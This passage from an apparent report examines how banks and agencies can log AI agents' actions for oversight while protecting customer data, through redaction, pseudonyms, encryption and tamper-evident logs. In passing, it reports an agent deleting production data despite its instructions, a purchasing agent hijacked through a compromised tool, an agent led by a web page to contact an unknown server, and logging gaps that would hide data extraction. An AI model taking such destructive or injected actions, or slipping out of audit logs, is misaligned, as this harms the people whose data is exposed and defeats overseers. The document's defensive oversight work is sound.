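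A log with unnoticed gaps can be worse for a bank than no log. If Copilot had opened Keller's file for an intruder and left no log entry, her brokerage firm could in good faith have notified other customers of the breach but not her.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports a similar problem in the tool that Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents. Microsoft's documentation stated that administrative activities were logged by default for all customers. In August 2025, however, four kinds of change produced no log entry: removing an agent's login requirement, switching off the log of its conversations, sharing it with more people and publishing a new version. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to the public, stopped recording its conversations and extracted its data without any of this appearing in the audit log.

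Microsoft fixed the logging by early October 2025. In November, two of the four events were again missing from some tests, including the one for switching off the conversation log. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce the problem. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring tools, and Pistachio also has a commercial interest. However, Microsoft confirmed the original Copilot Studio gap and changed both products after the reports.

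A bank can easily test for such gaps by having an agent open a known file, changing one of the agent's settings, and checking a day later whether the expected entries exist. It should repeat the test after updates, because in the Copilot Studio case entries disappeared again after Microsoft restored them.

### What the Five Eyes agencies asked for

On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, an intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, published joint guidance on AI agents, as CISA (2026) announced. It asks for far more than Cowork's default telemetry provides. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the full text, tells organizations to monitor all of an agent's operations and "not just the inputs and outputs". Its list covers prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning,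 decisions and actions. Organizations should also:

- record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved
- compare what agents report with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems
- give agents no write access to logs, and have a person review any request to delete them
- give every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys

The advice to compare sources is the most useful part, because each capture point has different gaps. If the Keller agent reports that it sent one e-mail and the mail server logged two, the bank knows something is wrong without reading either message.

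The advice to monitor a model's internal reasoning is harder to follow because Anthropic leaves that reasoning out of its transcripts, and the main Cowork events don't include it either. A bank that wanted it would have to capture it elsewhere, if the vendor makes it available at all.

The agencies admit that complete logs are difficult to use. Long chains of reasoning and large contexts produce huge files, and much of the data is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. A log of every model call in the Keller session fits that description. The guidance recommends "storage-efficient logging methods" but doesn't explain how to choose what to leave out. It warns that the sensitive information in agent systems makes them an attractive target, but offers little advice on protecting the logs from people authorized to read them.

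One reason may be that the agencies didn't have cases like Keller's in mind. They advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which rules out most work on bank accounts and benefit files. Banks and government agencies already use agents for that work, so they have to apply the monitoring advice to data that the guidance would have kept away from agents.

The guidance isn't binding, unlike CISA's August logging architecture for federal agencies, but it may influence contracts. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) mentions a proposed clause that would require companies selling AI to the US government to preserve all relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. The clause wouldn't help if a company had deleted the logs before anyone noticed the incident.

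### Telling the agent from the person

When an agent works under its user's login, its telemetry can help distinguish its actions from the user's. If Cowork logged a database call at 9:03 and the database logged a query at the same moment, the agent probably made the query. This inference is unreliable if the user was also looking at accounts by hand then.

A separate login for the agent would remove the doubt, but it wouldn't be enough to establish who was responsible. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every log entry correctly names the agent, so the log looks legitimate. To find the attacker, an investigator has to know where the agent's instructions came from.

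An audit trail therefore needs to identify both the agent that carried out each action and the person on whose behalf it acted. Anthropic's transcripts of cloud sessions have separate fields for the two. When an agent owns the session, as in a scheduled task, the record gives the agent's number and, if known, the person who started it. The second field can be empty for sessions that begin with a Slack message, in which case the bank doesn't know on whose authority the agent acted.

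Cowork's `tool_decision` events record whether the user approved a call, rejected it, or had allowed such calls in advance. In the automatic mode, a classifier, which is a program that sorts requests into safe and unsafe, can make the decision, and the event then includes its verdict. The event shows that the software permitted the agent to e-mail the draft, but not whether bank policy allowed the analyst to share it with that colleague, and no setting in Cowork can change that.

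### How much an overseer needs to see

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) argues that ordinary monitoring of processors, memory and networks can't tell an operator what an agent did, why it did it, and whether it was allowed. A supervisor in a bank or agency also wants to know who acted and whether the result was right. How many of these questions a log can answer depends on how much content it has:

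| Question | Metadata only | Metadata plus tool inputs | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent or person acted? | Yes, if the agent has its own identity and the log names the user | Same | Also shows instructions that came from a web page or file |
| What did the agent touch? | The tools and folders, but not which customer | The customer number, the file and the recipient | Also what the tools returned |
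| Was it authorized? | Whether a person or a setting approved the call | Also whether the call broke a rule, such as one against outside recipients | Also whether it fit the analyst's request |
| Why did the agent act? | No | Rarely | In part: what it was asked and what it had read |
| Was the result right? | No | Often, if the reviewer can open the original data | Usually |

The middle column includes the agent's draft, which is a tool input because the agent passed the text to the tool that saved the file. Keller's supervisor can therefore check the draft against the bank's ledger, so the log doesn't need another copy of her account history.

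This fails when the original has changed or disappeared, as web pages often do. It also fails if the tool returned only part of the data, such as the last thirty days of Keller's transactions, and the agent treated it as complete. A bank could guard against both by storing the size of each result and a copy of any outside page, and relying on its own systems for the rest. Tool inputs contain much less protected data than the full session, but the bank still has to restrict access to them.

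Documented cases support this division, although there are few of them and some are experiments. Metadata would have been enough for the Copilot flaw, since one entry with a user, a file and a time would have exposed the access. It would also have been enough for the changes in Copilot Studio. In the AgentSight test, a record of network connections could have shown that the agent contacted an unknown server. An investigator would have needed the text of the web page to learn why, and without it might have blamed the user.

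A lean log is least adequate when an agent disobeys its instructions. Crowell & Moring describe a technology company whose agent deleted production data in the spring of 2026 while trying to fix a problem, although its system prompt had told it not to guess or run destructive commands. The logged command shows what the agent destroyed, but an investigator also needs the instructions to establish that it broke a rule. Anthropic's transcripts omit the system prompt but include project instruction files, which Claude receives as ordinary text from the user. A bank that uses Cowork should therefore put its standing rules in such a file or keep a dated copy of each version of its instructions.

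## Removing or disguising protected data in the log

Banks and agencies can try to remove or disguise protected data in an agent's log by recording facts about the data instead of the data itself, deleting names and numbers from the text, replacing them with pseudonyms, or encrypting them. A method is useful only if an overseer can still learn enough from the log and a thief can't recover much from it. The argument that oversight breaches confidentiality assumes that nobody can describe an agent's work without including protected data.

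### Recording facts instead of content

Suppose the agent's query in the Keller session returned fourteen rows: eleven incoming transfers and three payments to the cryptocurrency exchange. The session file keeps all fourteen. A structured log, which has a fixed set of fields, might contain only "read account, 14 rows, purpose: fraud alert" for this step.

The program that runs the agent should fill in these fields by counting the rows and copying the purpose from the alert. If the model writes the purpose, the overseer has to check one more statement by the agent.

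A useful log entry records more than the name of a tool. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show an agent sent a message, but not which request authorized the recipient, which policy permitted the message or whether it included private data. A bank can add a field for each of these missing details.

It can also log the result of a comparison, which *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a comparison fact. A trusted program with access to the full data checks whether two things match and records only the answer, for example "account belongs to the customer in the alert: yes". For the benefits agent, the entry "documents in file: 4, opened: 3" would show that the agent skipped a document, without revealing the claimant's illness.

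Xu and colleagues tested the idea on three small data-processing workflows with invented customers. They introduced faults, such as returning the wrong customer's records, and prepared 15 versions of each log. A diagnostic program then had to repair the fault using only the log. Of 210 faulty runs, 115 ended with the correct output when the program had only metadata, and all 210 did when it had comparison facts or the full log. A program that searched the logs for names and account numbers identified no customers from either reduced version.

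A separately written diagnostic program succeeded in 39 of 42 cases with comparison facts and in all 42 with the full log. In two of the three failures, the log with comparison facts lacked a setting that the program needed. Whoever designs a structured log has to guess what people will ask. If the log doesn't record which dates the agent's query covered, a reviewer can't find out whether the agent saw Keller's whole history.

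Even harmless-looking fields can identify people. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had picked out the right customer in 97 of 240 runs, succeeding at least once on each of the 15 versions of the log. Removing seven fields with row counts and similar figures stopped the attack without reducing the first program's repairs. The "14 rows" in Keller's entry could identify her to a colleague who can see how many transactions each account had that week. A range such as "10 to 20 rows" might be safer, but Xu and colleagues didn't test ranges.

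Structured facts and content can also go through the same pipeline and be separated at the end. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform that runs AI agents for scientific work. It always logs usage figures, but logs prompts and tool inputs only if the user has opted in. The central collector strips content from any entry that lacks a consent mark, even if the software that sent it has outdated settings. A bank whose laptops run different versions of Cowork could use a similar filter. Consent is a poor test for a bank, though, because the analyst would be giving consent for data that belongs to Keller.

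### Redacting free text

Fixed fields can't replace the analyst's instruction or the draft report, because a reviewer may need their exact wording. The usual approach is redaction, in which software finds the personal data and deletes it or replaces it with a placeholder.

It's best to redact the log before storing it, since the original may otherwise survive in backups. *Soei* (2026) examined the raw logs of one developer's coding agents and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions. The agents had repeated these strings in their own messages and passed them into commands. The study found none in a structured version of the log that was filtered before storage, but if its test looked for the same patterns as the filter, it would have missed any secrets the filter missed.

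Detectors of personal data work in three main ways:

- Pattern matching looks for fixed formats, such as the three, two and four digits of a US social security number.
- Named-entity recognition uses a trained model that labels words by their context, so it can find names that nobody has listed.
- A general language model receives the text with an instruction to list the personal data in it.

Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that originated at Microsoft, combines patterns with named-entity recognition.

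Automatic redaction works well on simple text. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on 100 invented résumés. One design, which combined pattern matching with a search for the applicant's name, caught 88.9% of the personal data. It missed the name of every reference because it searched only for the applicant's name and no pattern fits names in general. The other three designs used a trained model and caught everything. The fastest of these took about 13 milliseconds, which hardly matters next to a model call of about nine seconds. But the résumés were short and had the same layout, unlike a fraud analyst's notes.

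Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used 560 messier examples with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio missed 22% of the personal data in them, compared with 11% in clean text. The table shows the share that Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, missed in the messy text:

| Type of data | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 5% | 22% |
| Locations | 54% | 53% |
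| Phone numbers | 24% | 0% |
| Credit card numbers | 30% | 46% |
| Social security numbers | 0% | 8% |

The figure for Qwen and credit cards is probably too harsh. The model often labeled card numbers as social security numbers, which the test counted as a miss, although a redaction tool would still have removed the number. The test was lenient in other respects, giving full credit to a detector that found only part of an address.

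The most sensitive data can be the hardest to detect. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. The most sensitive group includes criminal offenses and data that European law specially protects, such as health data. Presidio found only 7% of the data in this group, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found just 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. This is worrying for the benefits agency, whose logs are full of references to illnesses. A language model would do better, but it would have to process the unredacted text, so the agency should run the model on its own machines or use a vendor that may lawfully see the data.

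Redaction can also remove the evidence an overseer needs while leaving enough for an attacker to identify the customer. When Xu and colleagues used pattern matching to redact their logs, the first diagnostic program found none of the 60 faults that involved another customer's records, because the placeholders hid whether the records belonged to the right customer. The attacker still identified the customer in 225 of 240 runs. In one of those runs, the clue was an e-mail address encoded in a form the patterns didn't match.

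Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) report in *Redakto* that redacted legal and medical texts were about as useful as the originals for the tasks they tried. Redaction probably does little harm when a task depends on the general meaning of a text. But checking whether an agent opened the right account requires comparing two identifiers, and ordinary redaction removes both.

### Identifying people from redacted text

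Even redacting every name and number in a text might not hide who it is about. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and removed their names. They then told language models, most of which had web search, to work out who each person was.

In a sample of 143 interviews, the models named the right person 75.1% of the time on average. After Presidio masked names, places and similar details, they still succeeded 62.0% of the time, and at least one model identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and a time span.

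Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34.2%, but an audit trail can't contain invented facts. Wen and Li trained a model to find identifying phrases, and removing those phrases cut the average to 35.1%. But in a bank's log, those phrases could be the facts that made an account suspicious.

These numbers would be lower for most bank customers, because everyone in the study had a public presence online and the sample included only interviews that at least one model had already solved. But Wen and Li cite earlier work in which a system identified 9 of 33 scientists from anonymized interviews that Anthropic had published.

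Redaction protects Maria Keller much better against outsiders than against the people who work with her data. The sentence "eleven transfers from strangers in four days, nearly all of it sent to a cryptocurrency exchange" contains no name or account number, but it probably fits only one account in the bank's database, which a dishonest employee could search. An outsider would have to rely on the web, where she may be hard to find.

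Companies are recognizable in the same way, which matters for supervisory information about banks. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) tested anonymization on transcripts of companies' earnings calls. After one method was applied, a small OpenAI model from 2024 still named 66.88% of the firms. A stronger method reduced this to 9.04%. A bank may therefore still be identifiable from an examination report after it redacts its own name.

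### Pseudonyms

If "[PERSON_1]" replaces every mention of a person named Keller, instead of a black bar, a reviewer can see that two entries concern the same person. These numbered placeholders are a simple kind of pseudonym, a substitute that only someone with a key or lookup table can trace back to the original. However, in the design by Yashwant and colleagues, a full name and a first name alone got different numbers, so a reader might think they belonged to two people.

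To link entries across many sessions, a bank needs a pseudonym that it can compute the same way each time. A common choice is a hash, a function that turns any input into a fixed-length code. The same input always gives the same code, and no practical method can run a good hash backwards. If Keller's social security number is 987-65-4321 and its hash begins with 7f3a, the log shows "7f3a" wherever her number would have been.

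This looks safe, but it isn't. A social security number has nine digits, so there are at most 10⁹, or a billion, possible inputs. An attacker can hash every number from 000-00-0000 to 999-99-9999 and look for the code in the log. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second needs this long:

10⁹ possible numbers ÷ 10⁹ hashes per second = 1 second

Some systems add a random value, called a salt, to each input before hashing it. If the salts are in the same database as the hashes, the attacker only has to repeat the search for each person. Searching for ten thousand customers would take less than three hours. If each entry has a different salt, the hashes for the same person no longer match, so the bank can't use them to link that person's entries.

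A keyed hash solves this problem. The standard version, HMAC, mixes a secret key *k* into the calculation. With *H* as the ordinary hash, *m* as the number, ‖ for joining two strings, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ as two values derived from the key, it is:

HMAC(*k*, *m*) = *H*(*k*₂ ‖ *H*(*k*₁ ‖ *m*))

The attacker can still list all the social security numbers, but can't compute their codes without the key. A typical 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing it is hopeless. If someone steals the key, however, the attack takes about a second again. An employee who can use the bank's pseudonym program doesn't need to steal the key, because they can enter Keller's number and search the log for the result. The bank needs to do the same search to find her sessions if she sues, so it should restrict and log the use of that program.

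A token vault works without a formula. It assigns each customer a random token and keeps the pairs in a protected table. The three methods compare as follows:

| | Plain hash | Keyed hash | Token vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an overseer link one person's events? | Yes | Yes, while the key stays the same | Yes, if the vault reuses the token |
| Who can trace a pseudonym to a person? | Anyone with a fast computer | Anyone who has the key or can use the program | Anyone who can read the table |
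| Can the bank cut the link for one person? | No | Not without changing the key for everyone | Yes, by deleting one row |
| What if the bank loses the key or table? | Not applicable | It can't compute matching pseudonyms | It can't trace any token |

The vault is the better choice if the bank may have to unlink customers from the log one at a time. A keyed hash is simpler if many systems must produce the same pseudonym without contacting a central table.

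Neither method stops an attacker from linking events. Once someone learns from a single entry that 7f3a stands for Keller, they can tell that every other entry with that code is about Keller too. The bank can limit this by changing pseudonyms every session, but then a supervisor can't see that agents have opened the same account forty times in a month.

Xu and colleagues measured this tradeoff by having an attacking program guess whether two logs concerned the same customer and data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 1 when pseudonyms stayed the same across runs. When they changed with every run, it scored between 0.50 and 0.96, depending on the workflow, possibly because other metadata still matched. The first diagnostic program still made all its repairs with either kind of pseudonym, and the second also made all 42 of its repairs with the changing kind. The attacking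 program found no customer's real identifier, but it used the same list of identifier formats as the program that inserted the pseudonyms. Both could therefore miss an identifier in an unlisted format that a person could still read.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators already use pseudonyms to oversee people on a large scale. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database tracks orders for stocks and options across exchanges and brokers. In 2012, the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA to plan it, after finding that tracing an order from one market to the next was impractical with older data sources.

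The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 would have required brokers to report customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. Brokers and others objected to collecting so much personal data in one place. In 2020 the SEC dropped these items but still required names, addresses and birth years. In February 2025 it stopped requiring those for US individuals as well. Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025) explains that, after a breach, criminals could use such details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. The SEC extended the change to foreign customers and companies in January 2026 and approved deleting the personal data already in the system.

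The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes how regulators can still follow a customer:

1. A broker converts the customer's social security number into an interim code, the transformed identifier (TID). It sends the TID, without the number, to a separate part of the system.
2. That part converts the TID into a second code, the CAT Customer-ID (CCID), which the broker never learns.
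3. Regulators use the CCID to follow the customer's orders across brokers and exchanges.
4. If they need a name, they look up an account identifier linked to the CCID and ask the broker that reported it.

FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* calls the TIDs "hashed". All brokers have to produce the same TID from the same number so that the system can link a customer's orders. If this step used a secret key, they would all have to share it, and a secret shared by so many firms is hard to keep. It is therefore important that the TIDs are in an isolated database, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) specifies, and that a second conversion follows.

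The system also shows that a pseudonym is only as reliable as the identifier it is based on. A foreign customer may give different brokers different government IDs and end up with several CCIDs, which makes it harder for regulators to see all of that customer's trading.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, own and run the audit trail database itself, and fund it with money from Congress instead of industry fees. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or its designee, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the head of the American Securities Association, a brokerage lobby group, welcomed the plan after calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive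 investor information". The association also objects to government surveillance, which the proposal does little to address because the government would own the database and could still ask brokers for names.

The audit trail is good evidence that oversight can start without names. A regulator can search pseudonymous records for suspicious trading and ask for a name only after finding something. NYSE, which runs several exchanges, told the SEC that it still needs the pseudonyms (CCIDs) for its oversight work, but it didn't ask for the names back. It is too early to tell whether asking brokers for names slows down investigations.

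The comparison with agent logs is limited for three reasons. An order has fixed fields such as a price, a quantity and a time, so the system's designers knew where the personal data was, whereas Keller's name could be in the instruction, the draft, an e-mail subject or a web page. The regulators' questions are also easier to answer without identities, because a pattern of trades can look manipulative whoever made them, but nobody can tell from a pseudonym whether an agent misread a medical letter. Finally, brokers hold the names and regulators hold the orders, but a bank holds both the names and the logs, so it has to separate them between its own departments.

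### Encrypting the text that has to stay

A bank can encrypt only the log fields whose text a reviewer may need word for word. Times, tool names and comparison facts stay readable, while the instruction and the draft can't be read without a key. Encryption limits who can see the protected data and when, but the log still contains that data, so encryption doesn't refute the claim that a full account needs it.

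The bank can require two people to approve each release of a key, for example a supervisor and a privacy officer. The simplest way is a rule in the software that stores the keys, but then whoever controls the software can bypass it. Alternatively, the bank can split the key *k* itself. It chooses a random string *r* of the same length, gives *r* to one person and *k* ⊕ *r* to the other, and deletes *k*. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. Either part alone is useless, but together they restore the key:

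*r* ⊕ (*k* ⊕ *r*) = *k*

If one person loses their part, the text can't be recovered, which is a serious problem if the law requires the bank to keep it. Other schemes avoid this by creating three parts, any two of which are enough to recover the text. Two-person approval is too slow for a supervisor who checks drafts every day and is entitled to see them anyway. It makes more sense for rare requests from outside the team. The bank should use a different key for each session, so that approving one request doesn't open the whole log.

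A thief who steals the log without the keys can still read everything the bank left unencrypted and see the approximate length of each encrypted text. An employee with a key can copy the text it decrypts.

An auditor can check some actions without decrypting them. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and Chang, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's operator turns a proposed tool call into numbers and encrypts them in a way that still allows arithmetic. An outside auditor computes a score from the encrypted numbers, and the operator uses the result to decide whether to allow the call. In a test on 1,252 examples, the system scored 0.840 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Encryption didn't change any of the decisions measured, so the errors came from the scoring method. A bank could use such a check as a first filter, but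 the score doesn't explain why an agent acted.

Encryption also offers a way to delete data from storage that nobody can erase. If the bank encrypts everything about Keller with a key used only for her data, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable, including backups. Engineers call this crypto-shredding.

Deleting data by destroying its encryption key works less well in an agent log than in a customer database, because a transfer from a stranger to Keller is data about both of them. If the bank encrypts the entry with Keller's key, it can't delete the stranger's data separately. If it uses the stranger's key, destroying that key at the stranger's request also removes part of the evidence about Keller. The bank also can't destroy the key while a law requires it to keep the record in readable form.

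The GDPR neither defines erasure nor mentions encryption keys, so it is uncertain whether destroying a key (crypto-shredding) counts as erasing the data. The best argument that it does is that the GDPR tells organizations to consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and without the key there are none. But the encrypted data still exists, and a forgotten copy of the key or a future weakness in the encryption could make it readable again. Crypto-shredding is probably defensible where the bank can show that it destroyed every copy of the key, but ordinary deletion is safer wherever the storage allows it.

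### The Keller log before and after

A bank would normally combine these methods. This is what they could do to the session file, with invented details:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Look into the alert on Maria Keller's account and draft a SAR if the pattern holds up" | Task: review fraud alert; user E-58; text encrypted |
| Account query | Query with Keller's social security number | Read account; customer T-7f3a; matches alert: yes; purpose: fraud alert |
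| Query result | Fourteen transactions with names and amounts | 10 to 20 rows; dates covered; reference to the bank's ledger |
| Web search | Name of the company that paid Keller; page text | One search; search words and page copy encrypted |
| Saving the draft | "SAR_Keller_draft" and its full text | Wrote case document D-20c1 to a restricted folder; text encrypted |
| E-mail | Colleague's address, subject and attachment | Sent D-20c1 to E-61; recipient inside the fraud team: yes |

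Calling a SAR a "case document" keeps it secret only if the bank also uses that term for documents that close an alert without a report.

The security team can tell from the right-hand column that the agent opened the correct account and sent nothing outside the team, so they don't need Keller's name in the log. The supervisor still has to decrypt the draft and compare it with the ledger, because no field in the table shows whether the agent got the facts right.

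An attacker who obtains only this version doesn't learn Keller's name directly. An employee who can also see the monitoring system may be able to identify Keller from the time alone. If the system raised a single fraud alert at 9:02, for Keller, and the agent opened T-7f3a a minute later, the employee can infer that the token is Keller's. The bank could round the times in copies it shares widely, but its security team needs exact times to match the agent's actions with entries in other logs.

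## Proving that a log is complete and unaltered

A bank's agent log is weak evidence about the bank itself because the bank holds it, even if the log is encrypted or the names in it are replaced. If Maria Keller sues because the agent sent her account history to the wrong person, the best evidence is a file that the bank wrote, stores and may be able to edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that making the log accept only new entries doesn't solve this if the bank runs it. Write-once storage, which broker-dealers can use for their records, protects only what the firm chose to put there.

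### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the program wrote them. It is complete if it has an entry for every event it is supposed to cover, and true if the entries describe what happened.

Suppose the agent had e-mailed the draft report on Keller to an address outside the bank. If an employee later edits the entry to show the colleague's address, the log loses its integrity. If the program never wrote an entry for the e-mail, the log is incomplete. If the program recorded the colleague's address from the start, the log is false, even though nobody has altered it.

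According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), international standards for financial auditing distinguish between whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Cryptography is very good at showing that a log has not been altered, but much less useful for showing that it is complete or true.

### Hash chains

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. The program joins the previous entry's hash to the new entry and hashes the result:

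*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

With invented entries, and hashes shortened to four characters, the log of the misdirected e-mail might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote case document D-20c1 | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | Sent D-20c1 to an outside address | 5c1e | a940 |
| 3 | Told the analyst that the draft is ready | a940 | 27bd |

An employee changes entry 2 to read "Sent D-20c1 to E-61", where E-61 is the colleague. The changed entry hashes to 8f02, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, a940, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the break. The employee can repair the chain by putting 8f02 into entry 3 and calculating a new hash for that entry, say 613c. The chain is then consistent, and only someone who kept the old final hash, 27bd, can tell that the log has changed.

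*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain on a simulated log of 10,000 agent events. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tried, but not at the last event, because no later entry contained its hash. It also did not expose any forks, in which the log's owner keeps two versions and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent by itself.

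*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a machine that an attacker may later take over. The machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer and uses it to authenticate the first entry. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at 10:00 finds only the current key. Because the hash can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys and so can't forge an entry from 9:02.

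This protects the bank from an intruder, or from an agent that gets access to its own log. It doesn't protect Keller from the bank if the bank also runs the trusted computer, because the bank then has the starting key and can calculate all the others.

### Merkle trees

An outsider who holds only the final hash of a chain needs every later entry, or at least its hash, to check a single old one. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries it looks like this:

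```
                root = H(A ‖ B)
               /               \
      A = H(h1 ‖ h2)      B = H(h3 ‖ h4)
        /       \           /       \
      h1        h2        h3        h4
      |         |         |         |
   entry 1   entry 2   entry 3   entry 4
```

Suppose an examiner has the root and the bank wants to prove that entry 3 is in the log. The bank sends entry 3 and two hashes, *h*4 and *A*. The examiner then calculates:

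1. *h*3 = *H*(entry 3)
2. *B* = *H*(*h*3 ‖ *h*4)
3. root = *H*(*A* ‖ *B*)

If the result matches the root that the examiner already had, entry 3 was in the log when the bank calculated that root. The examiner has learned nothing about the other three entries except their hashes.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log with 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576, therefore needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes

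20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, the full log would take about 537 million bytes.

The tree can also show that the bank hasn't rewritten old entries. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is *H*(old root ‖ *C*), where *C* is the root of the four new entries. The bank sends *C*, and the examiner checks that the old root and *C* produce the new one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a log that uses both kinds of proof. Auditors don't trust whoever keeps the log, so they repeatedly ask for proof that old entries are still there. In tests, the log handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second.

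The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how anyone can check these logs for suspicious certificates and for consistency. Although a bank can't publish its agent log, it can publish the log's root.

### Depositing the root

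The bank can deposit each new root with a regulator, an outside auditor or a timestamping service. The recipient gets 32 bytes, which don't reveal any entries. If the bank later edits an entry, the proof for the new version no longer produces the deposited root. The deposit also exposes forks, because two versions of the log have different roots.

Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a blockchain, a public database that no single party controls. They grouped events into batches of 100 and linked each batch's root to the earlier ones. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a network that runs on top of it. With deposits in place, the system exposed every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in the test.

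A bank and its regulator don't need a blockchain, because they can agree on who keeps the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues say much the same about parties that already have an agreed auditor. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents deal with each other and neither company trusts the other's choice of auditor.

The bank can rewrite its newest log entries without leaving evidence until it deposits a root that covers them. If the agents generate one event per second and the bank deposits a root after every 100 events, it has up to 100 seconds to alter an entry. Depositing after a set number of events also lets the recipient see when the agents are busiest, because roots then arrive more often. A fixed schedule, such as one root every minute, avoids this.

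The bank can still delete protected text when its retention period ends. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions, the bank's equivalent of Keller's draft would be encrypted and attached to a log entry. The system can delete the text but keep the entry, and the hash chain remains valid.

### Showing an auditor a single field

A Merkle proof reveals the whole entry, which is often too much. Suppose an outside security auditor wants to check whether the agent sent case documents only within the fraud team. The auditor needs only one field of the e-mail entry, "recipient inside the fraud team: yes", but would also see "document type: SAR draft" and learn that the bank may have reported Keller.

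The bank can avoid this by hashing each field separately before it builds the tree. For each field it picks a long random salt, *s*, and calculates a commitment:

*c* = *H*(*s* ‖ value)

The bank combines an entry's commitments into one hash, which becomes the entry's place in the tree. To disclose the recipient field, it sends the auditor four things:

- the value "yes" and its salt
- the commitments for the entry's other fields, without their values or salts
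- the hashes that lead from the entry to the root
- a reference to the deposited root

The auditor recalculates the commitment for "yes", combines it with the other commitments and computes the hashes up to the root. The bank can't claim "yes" if it originally recorded "no", because it would need a different value and salt that produce the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair.

The salt is essential if a field has few possible values. Suppose "document type" can only be "SAR draft" or "closing memo". Without a salt, the auditor can hash both phrases and see which result matches, just as an attacker can try every social security number. With a secret 128-bit salt, the auditor would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each phrase. The bank needs a new salt for every field of every entry, because if it reused a salt, equal values would produce equal commitments and reveal which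 entries match. When the bank deletes a value, it should also delete the salt, or someone could still test guesses against the remaining commitment.

Selective disclosure works best when the auditor decides what to ask for. If the bank chooses the entries, it can disclose many harmless e-mails and withhold an important one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs that an agent followed a policy

Sometimes even one field is too much to disclose. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data.

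Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which a trading agent proves that a customer's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. Suppose the limit is $10,000 and the order is for $7,500. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's side commits to the amount *v* with a random number *r*, by calculating *C* = *vG* + *rH*. Here *G* and *H* are fixed public points on a mathematical curve (this *H* isn't the hash function). The random *r* does the job of a salt.
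2. Anyone can calculate limit × *G* − *C*, which equals (limit − *v*)*G* − *rH*. This is a commitment to the unused part of the limit, $2,500, although nobody else can read that number from it.
3. The agent's side proves that the hidden number lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. If the order were over the limit, the difference would be negative and the proof would fail.

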